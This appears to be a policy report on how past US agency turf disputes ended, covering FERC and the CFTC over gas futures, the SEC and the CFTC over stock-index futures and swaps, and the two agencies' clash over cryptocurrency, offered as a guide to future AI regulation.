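# How Past Disputes Between US Agencies over New Technologies Were Settled, and What They Predict for AI

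## What a jurisdictional dispute is and the ways one can end

A jurisdictional dispute, known in Washington as a turf dispute, is a conflict over which public body may regulate something. An American agency can act only where a statute gives it power, and its jurisdiction is the subjects, firms and conduct that the statute covers. Disputes tend to start when a product arrives that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the statute.

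Natural gas futures are contracts to buy or sell gas at a set price on a later date. In 2006 Brian Hunter, a trader at the hedge fund Amaranth, sold large volumes of them in the last half hour before the exchange set their closing price, which sellers of physical gas also used. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas sales, called this manipulation of the gas market and fined Hunter $30 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had brought its own case over the same trades, and it joined Hunter in court against FERC. FERC relied on a 2005 law against manipulation "in connection with" gas sales, while the CFTC relied on an older law that gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures. In 2013 a federal appeals court sided with the CFTC. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping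 Jurisdiction*, a notice for a lawyers' discussion of the case, observed that Congress sometimes creates such disputes unintentionally, when a new program conflicts with an old one.

An agency gets its powers from a law called its organic statute. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that Congress can let an agency write binding rules, decide individual cases, demand documents and punish violations. Some agencies have none of these powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, publishes standards that companies adopt voluntarily. Congress also defines what each agency regulates, such as securities or drugs, and a new technology may meet two of these definitions at once or fit none of them well. Sharma and Rozenshtein give the example of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which might have authority over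 the use of AI in telecommunications but not in medicine or finance.

A jurisdictional dispute can be about which agency has to take on a problem, as well as which one gets to. Jacob Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) reviewed the research and found only mixed support for the idea that agencies always take as much power as they can. An agency may prefer to stay out of a field likely to cause controversy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said for years that it had no power over tobacco before it claimed some. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued all the way to the Supreme Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and lost there in 2007.

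### Overlap and gap

Gersen sorts grants of power by whether one agency holds the power alone and whether the agencies together cover the whole field. When two agencies have power over the same conduct, there is an overlap. When neither does, there is an "underlap", a term from the title of Gersen's 2006 article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*. "Gap" is a plainer word, and it also includes conduct that some agency could supervise but none does.

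Overlaps and gaps can have the same cause, because a statute vague enough for two agencies to claim a product is often vague enough for both to deny responsibility for it. Gersen suggests that Congress might even leave the boundary vague on purpose, so that agencies build up expertise in the hope of winning jurisdiction, though that may also set off an undesirable race to be first. One industry can have both problems at once. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, note that critics had attacked American financial regulation, then divided among five federal agencies, both for duplication and for leaving certain nonbank firms with no regulator.

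Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" for shared jurisdiction because agencies share a field in different ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, which is close to doing the same job twice. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture do the same job for different foods. Some projects, such as a power line across federal land, need approval from several agencies, any of which can block them. Sharing is also normal, since Farhang and Yaver's 2016 study, cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, found that the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies.

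Congress divides authority among agencies partly because each of its committees gains when the agencies it oversees gain. When the House passed a climate bill in 2009, the chairman of the Agriculture Committee insisted that the Department of Agriculture, rather than the EPA, certify farmers' emission offsets. Splitting power can also be a compromise. If lawmakers want car standards that weigh clean air against the costs to manufacturers, some might expect the EPA alone to favor clean air too heavily, and others might expect the highway safety agency alone to give too much weight to costs. The two agencies together might settle on standards everyone can accept. Other overlaps build up by accident as one Congress adds to the work of another. Whatever their origin, Freeman and Rossi expect overlaps to last, since committees are reluctant to give up oversight and agencies resist losing territory.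 This affects how disputes end, because Congress has the most power to redraw a boundary but also has members with a stake in leaving it alone.

Conflicts between federal and state bodies work differently. A state needs no grant of power from Congress, because it has a general power to protect health and safety within its borders. States may therefore already regulate something that no federal agency does. Where state and federal law conflict, the Constitution makes federal law supreme, and lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. The president can often order two federal agencies to end a dispute, but cannot give that order to a state medical board.

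### Five ways out

A dispute can end when a court rules, Congress passes a statute, the agencies sign an agreement, the president issues a directive, or one side gives way. Many disputes need more than one of these.

A court can act only when someone with a concrete injury sues, usually a company facing a fine or a rule, or a state. Agencies sometimes join the case, as the CFTC did in support of Hunter. The ruling binds the parties, and as precedent it binds lower courts, across the whole country if it comes from the Supreme Court. A higher court can reverse it, and Congress can change the statute. Courts are bad at dividing authority between agencies. Gersen found that judges faced with two agencies go to great lengths to conclude that only one is in charge. In 1979, for example, a federal appeals court in California gave the Interior Department authority over air quality on offshore oil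 rigs and excluded the EPA, on the ground that a second regulator would frustrate the first. Choosing one agency settles the case, but in Gersen's view it also defeats whatever purpose Congress had in appointing two.

A statute is the strongest remedy and the hardest to get. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but it needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. In practice, it also needs the support of the relevant committees. Once enacted, a statute binds agencies, courts and companies, and it can displace state law. Only another statute can repeal it, although a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution.

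The memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement on how agencies will divide their work or share information, is far more common. Freeman and Rossi call it perhaps the most pervasive tool of coordination in the federal government. Agencies usually sign MOUs voluntarily, and many are fewer than ten pages long. They look like contracts, but courts generally will not enforce or review them, so a company cannot normally hold an agency to one. Either agency can withdraw, and an MOU cannot change a statute. Congress can order agencies to sign one, with mixed results. In 2010 it gave FERC and the CFTC 180 days to agree on their boundary, but they did not sign until January 2014. Having many agreements does not mean a dispute is settled, either. Freeman and Rossi cite a count of 71 in food safety, where Congress's own auditors had found "ineffective coordination" in 2008.

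Presidential direction can take the form of an executive order, a memorandum or a meeting in which a White House official tells two agencies to agree. It binds the officials whom the president can command, but not courts or states. It cannot give an agency power that Congress withheld, and the next president can revoke it. Freeman and Rossi add that, politically, such efforts are more likely to succeed where they do not directly conflict with a design that Congress chose deliberately.

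The last way a dispute can end is for one side to withdraw. An agency can drop its lawsuit, repeal its rule or announce that the matter belongs to someone else. It needs no one's permission to do this, but the withdrawal binds hardly anyone. New leadership can reassert jurisdiction, though if that means issuing a new rule, the agency must justify the change well enough to satisfy a court. Withdrawal is also the outcome most likely to leave a gap in regulation, because the remaining side may be unable or unwilling to regulate. Tobacco shows how little an agency settles by disclaiming jurisdiction. In 1996 the FDA reversed its old position that it lacked power over cigarettes, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none, and Congress granted the power in 2009.

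### Who reads the statute

All five ways of ending a dispute depend on what people expect a judge to do, since an agency that expects to win in court has little reason to compromise. For forty years, the main rule for judging an agency's reading of a statute came from *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. If the statute was clear, the court followed it. If it was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the words differently. Courts had deferred to agencies before, but according to Merrill and Hickman in *Chevron's Domain*, they had to do so only where Congress had expressly given the agency power to define a term. *Chevron* treated ambiguity as giving the agency that power too.

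Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether courts should defer to an agency when the ambiguous words set the limits of the agency's own power. In a 1988 case, Justice Brennan doubted that Congress would let an agency define its own jurisdiction. Justice Scalia replied that questions about jurisdiction could not be separated from other questions, because almost any reading of a statute widens or narrows what an agency can do. Two years later, in *Adams Fruit Co. v. Barrett*, the Court refused to defer to the Labor Department on whether injured farm workers could sue their employers, a matter that Congress had given to the courts. The justices wrote that the department could not use its power to set vehicle safety standards to "bootstrap" itself into an area where it had no jurisdiction.

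Scalia's view won in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). The FCC had set deadlines of 90 and 150 days for local governments to decide on applications for wireless antennas, and the city of Arlington, Texas, argued that Congress had never given the FCC authority over the matter. The Court held, six to three, that an agency's reading of its own jurisdiction should get the same deference as its other readings of the law. The lawyer Andrew Grossman thought the opinion might mark the most abrupt change in administrative law in at least 13 years. He thought the opposite result would also have been a sharp break, because judges could then have resolved statutory ambiguities without deferring to the agency in nearly every regulatory case.

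The ruling rewarded agencies for claiming jurisdiction. It helped them less when two agencies administered the same statute and disagreed, because courts then tended to defer only to the one they considered in charge. Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* reports that the law professor Catherine Sharkey expected agencies to respond with "self-help measures" to establish their jurisdiction. As an alternative, she proposed that courts ask the other agencies in the field for their views before deciding.

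Then, in June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that judges must use their own independent judgment about what a statute means. An agency's view can still persuade a court, Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion, and earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* stand until someone overturns them. But courts no longer owe agencies the deference that *City of Arlington* had extended to questions about their own jurisdiction. The end of *Chevron* also removed the basis of the 2005 *Brand X* ruling, which had let an agency override a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous law. Sharma and Rozenshtein expected more lawsuits and uncertainty as a result, and thought the courts' growing demand that Congress speak explicitly before an agency takes on a "major question" of policy would make both worse.

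A bold claim of jurisdiction over a new technology will probably help an agency less than it once did. The agency that publishes a rule first still shapes the argument, but it no longer starts with a legal advantage. Two agencies that agree gain no automatic advantage either. Even under the old doctrine, Freeman and Rossi had concluded that judges would respect coordination that improved an agency's reasoning, but were unlikely to defer merely because two agencies agreed.

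### The president and the independent agencies

While courts were taking back the power to interpret statutes, the president was gaining control over the officials who apply them. Many of the agencies in technology disputes are independent, such as the FCC, the FTC, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Commissions run them, and Congress designed them to be partly insulated from the White House. An order President Clinton signed in 1993 required most departments to send their major rules to the White House for review before publishing them, but exempted the independent agencies.

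Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February 2025, ended that exemption. It requires independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House. The only exception is the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy. The order also makes the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. Officials may not argue for a different reading in a rule or a lawsuit without permission from one of them. If agencies follow the order, two of them can no longer go to court with opposite readings of their statutes, as FERC and the CFTC once did, without that permission.

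Whether the president could punish a commissioner who ignored such an order was a separate question. The 1935 ruling *Humphrey's Executor* had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, and that an agency uses that power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. He concluded that those who use it must be "removable by the President at will".

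The decision itself concerned only the FTC, but Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can likely now fire members of dozens of commissions at will. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would upset the structure of the FCC and the SEC, and the law professor Gillian Metzger was surprised by how broad its language was (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The FCC and the SEC may be more exposed than the FTC was, because their statutes do not explicitly protect members from dismissal and lawyers had only presumed that protection. The Federal Reserve is the exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against the president's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as resting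 on the narrow ground that Cook had no chance to answer the charges.

The Congressional Research Service says Congress could respond by taking powers back from the commissions, or by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before they can act. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a law taking powers back, because it would shrink presidential power.

So presidential direction, once a doubtful way to settle disputes that involved a commission, is now a quick one. But it has not ended turf disputes. The FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture answered to the president all along, and food safety still ended up with its 71 agreements. One reason, according to Gersen, is that whoever coordinates agencies depends on them for information, and each agency has a motive to slant what it reports. Companies and states can also still sue, and after *Loper Bright* judges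 do not have to defer to the interpretation of the law that the White House has made the agencies adopt.

### Counting the years

To make disputes comparable, this report dates each one from the first formal clash. That is the first lawsuit, rule, order or official statement in which one public body claims power over something that another body also claims, or denies that the other body has that power. Private complaints do not count, nor do years when the technology existed but no agency took an interest in it.

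Each dispute has two end dates, one for the interim settlement and one for the durable settlement. The interim settlement is the first arrangement that the disputing bodies actually followed, whatever its legal form. The durable settlement is an arrangement that survived a change of administration or that Congress wrote into a statute. Its date is the day it took effect, because a later change of administration only confirms that it lasted. Arrangements that agencies have made among themselves since January 2025 have not yet gone through such a change, so they count as durable only if Congress has enacted them.

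Under this rule, the dispute over gas futures began in July 2007, when FERC and the CFTC each brought a case over Amaranth's trades, and ended five years and eight months later, when the appeals court ruled in March 2013. That ruling has stood through three changes of administration, so the interim and durable settlements have the same date.

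## Stock-index futures and swaps: the SEC and the CFTC, 1974 to 2010

The CFTC won its case over gas futures because of the phrase "exclusive jurisdiction", which Congress put into law in 1974. The SEC was the first agency to contest that jurisdiction, in a dispute that began over mortgages and soon extended to the stock market.

### What the two commissions regulate

A security is a stake in a venture that someone else runs. A share gives its holder part of a company's profits, and a bond pays interest and eventually returns the money lent. Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. The SEC requires companies that sell securities to the public to disclose their finances, and it polices fraud, brokers and stock exchanges.

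A future, like the gas contracts that Amaranth traded, fixes the price of a later purchase or sale. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling 2003) gives the example of a trader who commits in February to buy 5,000 bushels of corn at $2.20 each. If the price rises to $2.30, the trader makes $500. The deposit on this $11,000 of corn might be only about $500, so a small change in price can double the trader's money or wipe it out. Hardly anyone takes delivery of the corn. The buyer of an option instead pays a fee for the right to trade at a set price and can let that right lapse. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments. A company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate might pay a dealer a fixed rate and receive a variable one, which protects it if rates rise.

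Futures, options and swaps are derivatives, meaning their value depends on the price of something else. Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to take over the regulation of futures from an office in the Department of Agriculture. The CFTC's main job was to prevent manipulation and excessive speculation, and the law required futures to trade on exchanges that the agency supervised.

In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit suggested a simple division in which the SEC would oversee the raising of money for businesses and the CFTC would oversee the trading of risk. He added that options do not fit this division. An option on a share raises no money for the company, yet since 1973 the SEC had been regulating exchanges that traded such options.

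Futures on a share index also blur the division between securities and futures. An index such as the Standard & Poor's 500 tracks the combined value of a basket of shares, and a future on the index pays out in cash according to its level on the settlement date. The contract has the form of a future, but its value comes entirely from securities. A trader could use it to manipulate share prices or to get around the rules on buying shares with borrowed money.

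GAO's *CFTC and SEC* (2000) traces the dispute to three provisions that Congress enacted together in 1974. They broadened the definition of a commodity to cover almost anything, including securities, gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures, and preserved the SEC's existing power over securities. Each commission could therefore cite the statute to support its position.

### From mortgage certificates to the accord

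In September 1975 the CFTC let the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, offer futures on certificates backed by the Government National Mortgage Association, or GNMA. Each certificate paid its owner a share of the income from a pool of home loans, and the government guaranteed the payments. The certificates were securities and, under the new definition, also commodities. On 13 November the SEC wrote to the CFTC's chairman, asserting that the new contracts were securities within its jurisdiction. The CFTC replied that they were futures and under its jurisdiction alone.

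Earlier in 1975, the SEC had asked Congress to take securities out of the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, and Congress had refused. The SEC asked again in 1978. Congress refused again and only told the CFTC to "maintain communications" with the SEC, so the futures kept trading.

In February 1981 the SEC responded by approving *options* on the same certificates at a rival exchange, the Chicago Board Options Exchange. To protect its lucrative market in GNMA futures, about 2.3 million of which traded that year, the Board of Trade asked the federal appeals court in Chicago to set the approval aside. In November the court put the new options on hold until it could rule. On 7 December the two agencies announced a deal, which became known as the Shad-Johnson accord after SEC chairman John Shad and CFTC chairman Philip Johnson.

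The Seventh Circuit ruled anyway in March 1982, in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC*. The CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction over options "involving" futures contracts, and the decision depended largely on the meaning of "involving." The SEC argued that it meant only options to buy or sell a future. The majority read the word more broadly and held that it also covered options on GNMA certificates, since futures on the certificates already existed and served much the same purpose. It also held that the SEC's own statute gave the agency no power over the options.

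After the ruling, nobody could sell the options, because the court had put them under the CFTC's jurisdiction. The CFTC had suspended trading in commodity options in 1978 because of persistent abuses, and Congress had written the ban into law. The court also held that the agencies could not alter their jurisdiction by agreement, so the accord's treatment of options had no legal force. An SEC commissioner complained of the decision's "awesome breadth and imagination". A week after the ruling, the chairmen of both agencies told a Senate subcommittee that they still stood by the accord.

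Congress rescued the accord between the SEC and the CFTC by enacting it almost word for word, with effect from January 1983, and the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling as moot. The SEC was given jurisdiction over options on securities, including GNMA certificates and share indexes, while the CFTC was given futures on government securities and broad share indexes, along with options on those futures. An index future had to settle in cash, be hard to manipulate, and reflect the whole market or a substantial segment of it.

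Congress made one substantial change to the agencies' agreement by giving the SEC a veto over new index futures, instead of only requiring the CFTC to consult the SEC before approving them.

### The ban on single-stock futures

The accord dealt with futures on single shares by prohibiting them. It also ruled out futures on narrow indexes that failed its tests.

Officials at both agencies told GAO that the ban was meant to be temporary. They had planned to study whether to lift it, and the SEC said the study was due five years after the accord. But the market falls of 1987 and 1989 left them with more urgent work, and they never did the study. The official reason for the ban was that such futures could stand in for shares and let traders avoid securities law. Johnson (2005), whose name the accord bore, gave a more bureaucratic reason. He wrote that the CFTC had refused to let the SEC share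 in regulating any future because it feared this would encourage other regulators to ask for the same. The two accounts are compatible, since the CFTC refused the shared supervision that could have dealt with the danger to securities law.

Despite the ban, investors could reproduce a single-stock future by buying one kind of option and selling another. By March 2000, American exchanges traded options on more than 2,600 stocks. In 1997 the SEC approved options on the Dow Jones transportation and utilities indexes, but in 1998 it vetoed futures on the same two indexes, partly because they contained too few stocks. The Board of Trade sued, and in 1999 the Seventh Circuit threw out the veto as poorly supported.

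Even so, the SEC was still defending the accord before Congress in 1999. In March 2000 the two agencies tentatively agreed to regulate single-stock futures together, and in December Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which lifted a 19-year ban on them, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. regulators adopt rules for single stock futures*. The CFTC alone now regulated futures on broad indexes, while the two agencies shared regulation of futures on narrow ones. A numerical test determined which indexes were broad. According to a CFTC summary, a broad index would normally need at least ten securities, with none making up more than 30% of its weight.

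US exchanges probably lost little business to the ban. Single-stock futures were already traded on nine foreign exchanges, but they made up less than 1% of foreign futures trading in 1998. Two US markets for them opened after the ban ended, and Johnson reported that one had closed by 2005.

### A product that fitted both statutes

The accord had settled who regulated options, but not who would regulate new kinds of products. In 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade "index participations", and two other exchanges soon followed. The buyer paid cash up front, received payments in place of dividends, and could hold the contract indefinitely or cash it out at the value of a share index on set dates. For the buyer, this resembled investing in a fund that owned shares, but there was no fund. The seller owed the index's value on a future date, as the seller of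 an index future does.

The SEC approved the contracts in April 1989, and the futures exchanges sued with the CFTC's support. Easterbrook found the product "no less a future than it is a security". Under *Chevron*, he would normally have deferred to the responsible agency, but here two agencies each had a reasonable reading of their own statutes. He assumed both readings deserved respect, which made the product both a security and a future, so the 1974 clause gave the CFTC sole jurisdiction over it.

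The SEC had argued that investors would lose a useful product, since no futures exchange had offered to trade it. Easterbrook answered that a contract's legal nature could not depend on who first proposed to sell it. He added that an identical contract based on wheat prices would not be a future under the SEC's reasoning and plainly would not be a security, so neither agency could have allowed it.

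He thought the accord had "addressed a symptom rather than the problem". Exchanges design new products to differ from old ones, so the dispute would recur with each new product unless Congress merged the agencies or divided their functions more cleanly. The SEC wanted jurisdiction over every product based on securities. The CFTC replied that having two regulators encouraged experimentation, because a product could reach the market if either one approved it. The case counts against the CFTC's argument, since one regulator had approved the product and it still came off the market because the other had exclusive jurisdiction.

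### Swaps and the 1998 concept release

The swaps market developed in the 1980s without a regulator. The dealers were mostly large banks and securities firms, which the CFTC did not normally supervise. Jickling suggests that banking regulators may have welcomed the income from swaps, since banks had been losing money on lending. Securities firms put their swaps business into affiliates over which the SEC had little authority.

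A court could still decide that swaps were really futures, which would make them illegal and unenforceable because futures had to trade on a supervised exchange. The CFTC promised in 1989 to leave most swaps alone. In 1993, with new authority from Congress, it formally exempted swaps if the parties were institutions or wealthy individuals, negotiated their own terms and did not trade on a central platform. It kept its powers against fraud and manipulation.

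By 1997 the face value of outstanding interest-rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion, though their market value was around 3% of that. Several companies and public bodies had suffered large losses. On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release" seeking comments before the agency proposed any rule. The CFTC asked whether dealers should register, hold capital and report their trades. It said it had no "preconceived result" in mind and promised that new restrictions would not apply to existing contracts.

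The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected and questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction. Their worry was partly legal. The SEC explained that the CFTC could attach a regulatory regime to its exemptions only if swaps were already futures or commodity options. Merely asking about such a regime might therefore cast doubt on contracts worth trillions of dollars. Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, told senators that the release troubled everyone with an interest in the market. The Treasury drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Born (1998) urged the Senate Agriculture Committee to consider the bill very carefully.

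The 1975 dispute was over which agency would have jurisdiction. This time, the three objectors did not plan to regulate the swaps market themselves. They wanted to keep the CFTC from regulating it, so the market would have no regulator if they won.

Born's opponents prevailed after she left the CFTC in 1999. That autumn, a White House economist wrote in a memo that the agencies had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences (Williams 1999, in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*). In November all four agencies, acting as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, unanimously recommended that Congress change the law to exclude most swaps between large, sophisticated parties. Congress did so in the December 2000 act that also lifted the single-stock ban. *From bombs to boons*, a history of the period, looks beyond the agencies' rivalry and attributes the outcome to a change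 in how people understood derivatives and financial risk.

### How much the exclusion contributed to the 2008 crisis

The argument about blame centers on credit default swaps, in which a seller promises to compensate the buyer if a loan or bond goes unpaid. The insurer AIG had sold many on securities backed by risky mortgages. The law had not required it to set money aside for possible payouts, and in September 2008 it needed a government rescue.

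A majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, called the 2000 act "a key turning point". The majority argued that credit default swaps made risky mortgage securities easier to sell and let investors place several bets on the same loans. When house prices fell, no one knew which banks owed what to whom, which deepened the panic. The law professor Lynn Stout went further in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011), tracing the crisis "first and foremost" to the act.

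Three members of the inquiry dissented. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011) pointed out that housing bubbles and bank failures had also struck European countries with different regulators. They considered cheap foreign capital, bad mortgages and reckless concentration of risk more important, and they blamed the people who used derivatives rather than the instruments. They thought derivatives unrelated to credit, such as interest-rate swaps, played no meaningful part in the crisis. The economist René Stulz also concluded that credit default swaps did not cause the crisis, and found that the market for them worked well for much of its first year.

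The dissenters make the stronger case that the losses began in mortgages. But they conceded that ineffective regulation and supervision were partly to blame for AIG's failure, and the act probably mattered there. What the CFTC would have done without the act is less clear. The agency had exempted swaps for years, and the 1998 release proposed no rule. Even the inquiry's majority found that regulators had often failed to use powers they already had. But the act prevented the CFTC from reversing its position as the market grew.

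Congress reversed course in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It gave the CFTC most swaps, including those on interest rates and broad indexes, and gave the SEC "security-based" swaps, such as those tied to one company's shares or debt. The two agencies share authority over swaps that combine features of both types. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* says that parties must now report every swap to a data repository.

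### The dates and the gaps

| Product | From 1983 | From 2000 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on shares and share indexes | SEC | SEC | SEC |
| Futures on broad share indexes | CFTC, with an SEC veto | CFTC | CFTC |
| Futures on single shares and narrow indexes | Banned | Both agencies | Both agencies |
| Swaps between large institutions | Unclear; the CFTC exempted most from 1993 | Mostly excluded from regulation | Divided between the agencies |

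The first dispute began with the SEC's letter of November 1975. The accord of December 1981 settled it provisionally, just over six years later. The agencies acted on the accord before Congress voted, and the CFTC approved the first stock-index future in February 1982. The statute of January 1983 provided the lasting settlement, about seven years and two months after the letter. It left single-stock futures illegal until 2000, and its only rule for products like index participations was the clause that gave them to the CFTC.

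The swaps dispute lasted two years and seven months, from May 1998 to December 2000. The 1999 recommendation changed no rules, so the 2000 act was both the interim and the durable settlement. It was reached much faster than the settlement over stock-index futures, and it left most of the swaps market without a regulator for almost ten years.

Dodd-Frank filled that gap but kept both agencies and the line between their products. The agencies were still clarifying that line in an agreement of March 2026. The act also left the CFTC's dispute with FERC to the courts because, as Hamilton (2010) noted, it preserved FERC's existing power over manipulation. The CFTC's main powers still covered derivatives, not everyday trading in the underlying commodities, so no federal agency would have full power over the buying and selling of a new asset that was not a security.

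## Cryptocurrency: the SEC and the CFTC, 2014 to 2026

Cryptocurrency was that new asset. A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people own and transfer through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a bank in charge. Bitcoin, the first one, appeared in 2009. Start-ups later created and sold their own tokens to raise money, and buyers traded them on online exchanges.

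The choice of agency largely decided how much regulation there would be. If a token is a security, the SEC's disclosure rules apply to its issuer, and an exchange that lists it has to register with the SEC. If it is only a commodity, far fewer rules apply. In the spot market, where people buy the token itself for immediate delivery, the CFTC can sue over fraud and manipulation, but it has no general power to license exchanges or to tell them how to hold customers' money.

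### One token under the *Howey* test

In the 1940s the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of its Florida orange groves, and most buyers also hired a sister company to tend the trees, sell the fruit and pass on the profits. Neither land nor oranges are securities on their own, but in 1946 the Supreme Court held that the land and the service contract together made up an "investment contract", which Congress had listed as a type of security without defining it. Under the *Howey* test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

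Ether, the token of the Ethereum network, can be classified as either a security or a commodity. Its developers sold about 60 million ether in the summer of 2014, a year before the network existed. By 2018 people were trading ether on exchanges around the world.

| Part of the test | Buying from the developers in 2014 | Buying on an exchange in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | Buyers paid bitcoin worth about $18 million | Buyers paid, usually to a stranger |
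| Common enterprise | The developers pooled the money to build the network | The seller kept the money |
| Expectation of profit | Many buyers hoped ether would gain value once the network ran | Many buyers hoped the price would rise |
| Efforts of others | The network depended on the developers finishing it | Thousands of independent computers ran it |

The 2014 sale of ether looks like the orange grove sales that the Supreme Court treated as securities in SEC v. Howey, while the 2018 purchase looks more like buying gold. William Hinman, who then ran the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, took roughly this view in a June 2018 speech. He said that current sales of ether were not securities transactions, but he did not address whether the original fundraising had been one.

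The 2018 column is debatable, though. A fairly small group of developers still designed Ethereum's upgrades, and buyers could reasonably think that the price depended on them. *Howey* sets no point at which a network becomes independent enough of its founders, because the case was about fruit trees and the question did not arise.

Calling ether a commodity does not settle which agency has jurisdiction either. Ether could meet the broad 1974 definition of a commodity and also be sold as a security, just as oranges were a commodity while Howey sold securities based on them. The exclusive-jurisdiction clause that decided the index participations case does not cover spot trading, so judges had no statutory rule for deciding which agency should prevail over a token sold for immediate delivery.

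### Two agencies claim the same tokens

The CFTC moved first. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, told senators in December 2014 that the agency's responsibilities could extend to derivatives on virtual currencies. In September 2015 it settled a case against Coinflip, a small company whose website had matched buyers and sellers of bitcoin options without registering. Coinflip paid no fine, but the CFTC used the order to declare for the first time that bitcoin "and other virtual currencies" were commodities, which included tokens not yet invented. A federal judge in Brooklyn accepted that view in 2018 and let the CFTC sue over fraud in spot sales, while noting that other agencies might also have power over the same tokens.

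The SEC made its claim in July 2017, in a report on a venture called The DAO. In 2016 The DAO had sold tokens for ether worth about $150 million. Token holders were supposed to vote on which projects to fund and share the returns, but a hacker diverted about a third of the money before any project was funded. The SEC applied *Howey* and concluded that the tokens were securities. The holders' votes did not change this, because the founders and the "curators" they had picked decided which proposals reached a vote. The SEC brought no charges but warned other token sellers that securities law might apply to them.

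For a while the agencies mostly pursued different targets. The overlap became obvious in 2023, when each sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. In its March complaint, the CFTC described BUSD, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, as one of the commodities traded on Binance. In June the SEC alleged that Binance had sold BUSD as a security. A judge dismissed the SEC's claim about BUSD a year later.

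By then the agencies were regulating crypto mostly through enforcement rather than rules. The SEC brought 125 crypto cases between April 2021 and December 2024, according to *How SEC And CFTC Are Attempting To End Their 'Turf War'* (Riely, Boyle and Sadeghi, 2026), and digital assets made up nearly half of the CFTC's enforcement docket in the 2023 fiscal year. The SEC responded to complaints by saying that exchanges should register. But Riely and colleagues point out that existing rules generally kept securities and other assets off the same platform, so an exchange that registered with the SEC might have had to give up bitcoin and ether, which made up most of its trading.

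### What the courts decided about Ripple and Coinbase

In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, a payments company that had funded itself by selling a token called XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had sold securities when it sold about $729 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions, because those buyers knew they were giving money to Ripple and expected it to raise the token's value. Ripple had also sold a similar amount anonymously on exchanges. Buyers there could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller, so Torres ruled that those were not sales of securities. She wrote that the token itself was not a security, and she did not rule on sales between people who had nothing to do with Ripple.

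Her distinction has the odd result that securities law protects hedge funds but not the public. Less than three weeks after her ruling, Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, refused to follow it in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs. He reasoned that *Howey* does not distinguish between buying from the company and buying on an exchange. Neither judge's ruling binds the other. Torres fined Ripple $125 million in 2024. Both sides appealed, then dropped their appeals in August 2025.

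The Coinbase case might have settled whether trades between strangers on an exchange can be investment contracts. The SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in June 2023 for running an unregistered securities exchange, and named 13 tokens as securities. Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case go ahead. In January 2025 she paused it and gave Coinbase permission to ask the appeals court that question. A ruling from the appeals court would have bound every federal trial judge in New York. In February, under new leadership, the SEC dropped the case for good and said the decision did not rest on any view of the merits.

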